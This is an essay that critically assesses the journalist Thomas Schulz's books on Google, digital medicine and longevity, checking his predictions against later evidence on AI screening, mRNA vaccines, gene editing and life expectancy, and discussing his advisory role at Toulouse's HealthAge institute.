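Schulz was writing for a German public that already distrusted Google. In April 2014 Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, had published an open letter to the company titled "Why we fear Google". German publishers compete with Google for advertising, so they also had a commercial interest in criticising it. The retailer Galaxus refers to this distrust when presenting the book, explaining that people often criticise Google partly because they don't know what happens to their data.

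Schulz's book is less hostile to Google than *The Google File* by Torsten Fricke and Ulrich Novak, which came out in the same year. Its publisher, Langen Müller (2015), advertised *The Google File* as a "black book" and argued that people are no longer Google's customers but its product. The advertisement is not especially accurate. It puts Google's searches at more than 4,500 a second, but Google had reported 100 billion a month in 2012, which is nearly 40,000 a second.

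Schulz had the opposite problem. He had been inside the laboratories and seen the medical devices he described to DW, and he could ask the people who built them what they were for, while an outsider would have had to guess. But the people at a company's headquarters mostly believe in its work. Talking to them gives a detailed picture of what they think Google is doing, but a much poorer one of how it affects a rival or someone who wants a search result removed.

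The American journalist Steven Levy drew the same criticism for *In the Plex*, an earlier book on how Google works. Publishers Weekly found it engaging and insightful but "slightly starry-eyed". Levy and Schulz were both experienced reporters with good access, which suggests that their method contributed to the tone and that Schulz was probably not unusually gullible.

The later part of the book covers Google's struggles with the European Union over privacy, and the publisher's description says the EU was preparing to act against the company. That probably refers to the competition case of April 2015, in which the European Commission accused Google of favouring its own shopping service in search results. Competition law limits what a company may do to its rivals, so Google could break it even while complying with privacy law.

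The competition case turned out to matter more than most of the moonshots. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and in 2024 an American judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Evidence at the American trial showed that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google had fought to keep such figures secret, and a reporter who depended on the company's goodwill was unlikely to get them in an interview.

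## What do the books on medicine and longer life predict, and what has come of it?

Schulz has written two books on health since the Google book. *Zukunftsmedizin* ("Future Medicine"), published in May 2018, covers digital medicine, which means diagnosis and treatment based on large amounts of personal data, genetic analysis and software, including AI. *Projekt Lebensverlängerung* ("Project Life Extension"), published in September 2024, is about reaching 100 in good health.

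For the first book, Schulz interviewed more than 150 researchers, executives, investors, doctors and ethicists. He writes in the introduction that he wants to start a broader debate, not settle which drug or company will succeed. He still makes many predictions, and some of them can now be checked.

### The argument of "Zukunftsmedizin"

Schulz reports that nearly all experts see medicine at the start of a revolution. He opens with a health conference that brings 20,000 people to San Francisco every January. After midnight, about 30 guests in a hotel suite are discussing how gene therapy could cure cancer. One starts writing formulas on the wall, and the head of a drug company offers to pay for the redecoration. Schulz found the same excitement almost everywhere.

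His explanation is "convergence", a favourite word in Silicon Valley. Decades of work in chemistry, physics, materials science and robotics are merging, and computing speeds all of it up. Genetics matters most because it lets researchers treat living things as information. Schulz calls the gene the third basic unit that people are learning to control, after the atom and the byte. Once a patient's DNA is a data set, treating an illness becomes partly a computing problem. Technology companies are better at computing than anyone else, and they also want a share of an industry worth trillions.

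Schulz expects two main changes for patients. Doctors will fit treatments to a person's genes and other data instead of giving everyone the same drug. They will also use sensors and tests to find diseases such as cancer early, when they are easier to treat.

Schulz exaggerates the size of the market. He writes that health spending makes up the largest part of national income in most countries, but it was about 11% in Germany at the time and about 17% in the United States. The bigger problem is that he explains why technology companies would want to enter medicine but not why they would succeed. A company can handle data very well without knowing which protein a drug should target. He later narrowed his claim in an interview with the insurer Swiss Life, which a blog reposted in April 2024. He said Google was unlikely to become a drug company and that pharmaceutical companies would more likely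 buy computing services from others.

### The chessboard

Schulz explains why everything is speeding up by retelling the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of India for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the 64th. The first 32 squares hold about 4.3 billion grains, or roughly 100 tonnes, which an emperor could supply. But the 33rd square alone needs one grain more than the whole first half, and the full board needs about 18 quintillion grains, several hundred times the world's annual rice harvest.

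Schulz compares the first half of the board to the past 10,000 years, when progress was already exponential but felt linear. He writes that many scientists think the second half began around 2010.

The dates don't fit the story, because thirty-two doublings in 10,000 years is one about every 310 years, and at that pace the next doubling would last into the 24th century. A date near 2010 makes sense only for computers. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee started in 1958, assumed a doubling every 18 months, and reached the second half in 2006. Schulz seems to have applied a calculation about computing to all of human history.

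Faster computing does not guarantee faster medical progress. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline has since levelled off, but growth in drug development is still nowhere near that of computing.

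Computers speed up only some of the work of developing a drug. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, two for analysis and eight for experiments and trials. If the analysis becomes a thousand times faster, the total is still just over eight years. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

Schulz's best evidence is DNA sequencing. Reading a human genome cost around $100 million in 2001 and about $1,000 when the book appeared, a price that fell even faster than that of computing. He told Swiss Life that sequencing each cancer patient's genome had been unimaginable ten years earlier and was now easy. But a doctor who finds a mutation still needs a drug that works against it.

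### What AI was supposed to do for doctors

Schulz expected software to search for new drugs, recognise genetic disorders from a patient's face, and analyse tumour scans. It would also suggest treatments by comparing a patient's history with those of thousands of others. He thought machines would soon take over some of doctors' tasks completely, and that doctors would become part health coach and part data manager.

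Treatment planning got off to a bad start. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal documents describing unsafe and incorrect recommendations by IBM's Watson for Oncology, the most famous attempt. IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business in 2022. In drug research, the best example in Schulz's favor is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold is a major contribution to biology by a technology company, but knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

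The evidence for AI is strongest in reading scans. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet the full results of a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, the usual practice in much of Europe. In the second, AI software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk.

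Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. These are percentages of all cancers found at screening or diagnosed before the next one. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

This strongly supports Schulz's prediction that software would help read scans and save doctors work, but it is weaker evidence that AI saves lives. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers found might never have harmed anyone.

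By 2025 Schulz was stressing AI's limits. In the NIM Insights interview *AI Will Not Replace the Doctor–Patient Relationship, But It Can Improve It*, he said AI will never replace radiologists, if only because patients trust their doctors. That is a poor reason, because a woman being screened usually doesn't meet the radiologist who reads her mammogram. A better reason is that somebody has to handle unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes. Even so, a clinic that needs 44% less reading time can screen the same number of women with fewer radiologists. Schulz's 2018 prediction that machines would take over tasks has held up better than his later assurance about radiologists.

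He was more cautious about chatbots, warning that ChatGPT's medical answers are sometimes completely made up. He wanted more devices to be officially certified, as the Apple Watch's heart monitoring has been. He was most enthusiastic about tools that doctors help to develop and that give reasons a doctor can check.

### Moderna and Denali

Schulz's best example was Moderna, which had no approved product in 2018. The company works with messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. If the molecule gets into a cell, the body can produce its own medicine. Schulz wrote that a few years earlier every doctor would have called the idea crazy.

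In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after a trial with 30,000 volunteers in which it prevented 94% of cases. Schulz had explained the underlying technology to German readers more than two years before most of them heard of it. Biology had indeed become partly a data problem, but even in an emergency, almost all of the eleven months from genome to authorisation went to other work.

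Moderna is a weaker example of Silicon Valley's importance, because it is based near Boston and its main rival, BioNTech, is in Mainz, Germany. Schulz credits Moderna with developing the technology, but Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made the decisive discovery at the University of Pennsylvania.

Schulz gives more space to Denali, a company near San Francisco that aimed to defeat Alzheimer's disease. Its founders raised about $220 million within days in January 2015. After 390 days it was worth more than a billion dollars, which Schulz notes was six days faster than Facebook. Bill Gates met the founders in secret and had them explain their technology for two hours. One of them, Alexander Schuth, told Schulz that there was finally a chance of effective drugs.

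More than ten years later, Denali has no Alzheimer's drug on the market. In 2025 it applied for American approval of a treatment for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. The treatment uses a method of getting large molecules into the brain that could also carry an Alzheimer's drug. Meanwhile, established drug companies brought out the first medicines that clearly slow Alzheimer's. Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, slowed decline by 27% over 18 months in its main trial, but it doesn't stop or reverse the disease.

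The comparison with Facebook was misleading from the start, because Facebook's value depended partly on how many people already used it, while Denali's reflected only investors' hopes. Schulz knew the chances of success were low. In the slides for a talk in May 2019, he told his audience that 99.6% of all Alzheimer's studies had failed. The figure probably comes from a count of 244 drug candidates tested between 2002 and 2012, of which one reached the market, so it refers to drugs rather than studies.

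Denali's co-founder Marc Tessier-Lavigne, whom Schulz portrays with respect, became president of Stanford University. He resigned in 2023 after a review found manipulated data in papers he had co-written. The reviewers did not find that he had manipulated data himself, but they criticised him for failing to correct the record. He now runs Xaira, which started in 2024 with more than $1 billion to develop drugs with AI. That fits Schulz's account of where the money would go, though Denali shows that funding alone is little evidence of success.

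### Gene editing

Crispr is a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, and Schulz compared it to "search and replace" in a word processor. He wrote that heritable changes to humans were no longer a great challenge for scientists, and asked who should decide whether to allow them. Six months later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

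Schulz was right that the question was urgent, but he was wrong to call the technique easy. He Jiankui failed to produce the exact mutation he wanted, and the changes probably differed from cell to cell.

Gene edits that patients don't pass on to their children have done much better. In November 2023 Britain approved Casgevy, the first medicine based on Crispr. Doctors remove blood stem cells from people with sickle-cell disease, edit the cells and put them back. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients had no severe pain crises for at least a year. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit they made for his specific mutation in about six months.

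This is almost exactly the personalised medicine that Schulz described, but a treatment for one baby doesn't show that hospitals can do the same for millions. Schulz told NIM Insights that fully personalised medicine had turned out to be "far more complex than originally hoped" and would take quite some time.

### Who pays, who owns the data and who decides

In the 2018 introduction, Schulz asks whether everyone will be able to afford a longer life or health will become a status symbol. He also worries that companies will make money from patients' data, and that only an educated elite, a few rich people or a handful of American companies will benefit. Yet he thinks the hopes clearly outweigh the fears, partly because computers have so far always made everything cheaper.

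Eric Breitinger, reviewing Schulz's book on medicine in Mabuse-Verlag's *Buchbesprechungen* in late 2018, called it a successful overview but complained that Schulz neglected unproven promises and the question of who would benefit. He noted that two billion people lacked even basic medicines, and doubted that public insurers could keep paying for very expensive treatments that help only a few. He cited a gene therapy for blindness at $850,000 per patient and an immune therapy for leukaemia at $475,000. Casgevy, a later gene-editing therapy, cost $2.2 million in the United States.

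The criticism about cost is largely fair. Schulz raises the question more than once, but his optimism rests mainly on an assumption that the prices contradict. By 2025 he had moved towards Breitinger's view, telling NIM Insights that many new technologies are expensive and that public insurance doesn't cover them immediately.

By contrast, he had become less worried about health data, because lawmakers, especially in Germany, had always protected it strictly. But cancer researchers need thousands of genomes to find patterns, and he admitted that nobody has a clear solution to this conflict between privacy and research.

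Schulz also claims that progress can't be stopped, and that this is good because humanity has become better off with every decade. He still wants a debate because he thinks people can shape the future if they start early. These views are consistent, but "can't be stopped" is too strong. Many countries ban the birth of gene-edited children, and the bans appear to have been fairly effective so far.

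In *Heilswissenschaft*, the medical ethicist Urban Wiesing uses Schulz's introduction as his first example of exuberance about medicine. He distinguishes whether a future will come from whether it should, two questions that enthusiasts tend to merge. A long record of improvement doesn't answer the second question for any particular technology. Wiesing also complains that nobody holds forecasters to account, and cites Schulz's statement that a fully automated robot surgeon will probably not arrive until 2053, a date Wiesing calls questionably precise.

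The date almost certainly comes from a 2017 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Wiesing is still right about the precision, because a single year doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed. He is less fair when he presents Schulz as simply promising a new age. Schulz writes in the same introduction that not everything will work, that some wrong turns will be dangerous, and that the changes may take 15 years instead of five. The publisher of the 2019 paperback left out such caveats and announced that many of these dreams would come true in the next few years.

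The range Schulz gives for his forecast ends in 2033, so it is too early for a final verdict. He also allows that things may turn out completely differently, which makes the overall forecast almost impossible to refute. The individual examples are therefore a better test.

### "Projekt Lebensverlängerung"

The 2018 book already had a chapter called "200 Jahre leben" ("Living for 200 Years"). Most of the experts in it expected life expectancy to rise considerably, perhaps to 120, while some people in Silicon Valley hoped for 200 or even 500 years. Even 120 is extreme, because the average person would have to live almost as long as Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, the longest human life on record.

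In the 2019 talk, Schulz used a chart running to 2090 to ask whether life expectancy could reach 180. To rise that far from about 80, it would have to increase by roughly 1.4 years every year. In the countries with the longest lives, it has historically increased by about three months a year. Schulz put a question mark after the number, but showing the guess on a chart made it look more scientific than it was.

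The 2024 book has a more modest goal. According to the publisher's description in jpc's *Projekt Lebensverlängerung*, perhaps the greatest medical insight of the past decade is that people can live to a healthy 100 or even 120. Schulz again visits laboratories and Silicon Valley companies and meets doctors who want to defeat Alzheimer's and cancer with AI. But he also talks to nutrition experts and to "SuperAgers", old people whose memory is as good as that of much younger ones. He interviewed around 150 specialists, according to Premium Medical Circle's podcast *Project Life Extension*.

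The biggest change is that readers are now supposed to do something themselves. In 2018 Schulz insisted that he wasn't writing a health guide, and patients mostly had to wait for laboratories to invent something. According to its subtitle, the new book explains "what we must do ourselves", and the publisher lists diet, exercise, supplements and drugs among the topics. The goal has also shifted from more years to more healthy years. Manuel Puntschuh, a longevity doctor in Basel, takes the same view in Horizons' *A year of living healthily is incredibly valuable*, saying it doesn't matter whether he lives to 90, 100 or 120 as long as he enjoys it.

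There is good evidence that ordinary healthy habits lengthen life, but not that they extend it to 100 years. Yanping Li and colleagues (2018) followed more than 120,000 American health workers and examined their smoking, weight, exercise, alcohol use and diet. They estimated that a 50-year-old woman with healthy habits in all five areas could expect to reach 93, compared with 79 for a woman with none. For men the ages were about 88 and 76. Other differences between the groups, such as income, may explain part of the gap. No trial has yet shown that a drug or supplement makes healthy people live longer.

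Schulz's prediction that people born today will live to 100 is optimistic, though the headline of the Swiss Life interview quotes him as calling it a "conservative estimate". Kaare Christensen and colleagues calculated in 2009 that most babies born in rich countries since 2000 would reach that age, but only if life expectancy kept rising as fast as before. In October 2024, two weeks after Schulz's book came out, Jay Olshansky and colleagues reported that the gains had slowed since 1990. They expected no more than 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, unless treatments can slow ageing itself.

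Independent reviews of the 2024 book are hard to find, and the publisher and the podcast had an interest in promoting it. The publisher does ask whether a society can afford so many centenarians, a question enthusiasts often skip.

### The advisory post in Toulouse

Since 2024 Schulz has been on the advisory board of a centre for healthy longevity at Toulouse University Hospital, according to Life Summit, which calls it Europe's leading centre in the field. It is probably HealthAge, an institute the hospital founded with a local university and Inserm, the French medical research agency. *IHU HealthAge* (2024), an announcement from the Toulouse School of Economics, dates the institute's official launch to April 2024. HealthAge grew out of a centre for old-age medicine that Bruno Vellas has led since 2007. That centre runs a programme for monitoring older people's health.

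The post could help Schulz understand the research better, but it also creates a possible conflict of interest, because he advises an institution in a field he covers as a journalist. He joined in the year his book on the field appeared. A public hospital is less worrying than a company selling rejuvenation pills, but it also needs funding and benefits from favourable publicity. The German Press Code, the profession's voluntary rules, requires journalists who hold a second role to keep it strictly separate from their journalism.

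Life Summit doesn't say whether the post is paid or how much work it involves, and public discussion of it is hard to find. If Schulz writes about the institute or its researchers, the article should disclose his role so that readers don't have to learn of it from a conference biography. The post is not evidence that his reporting is biased.
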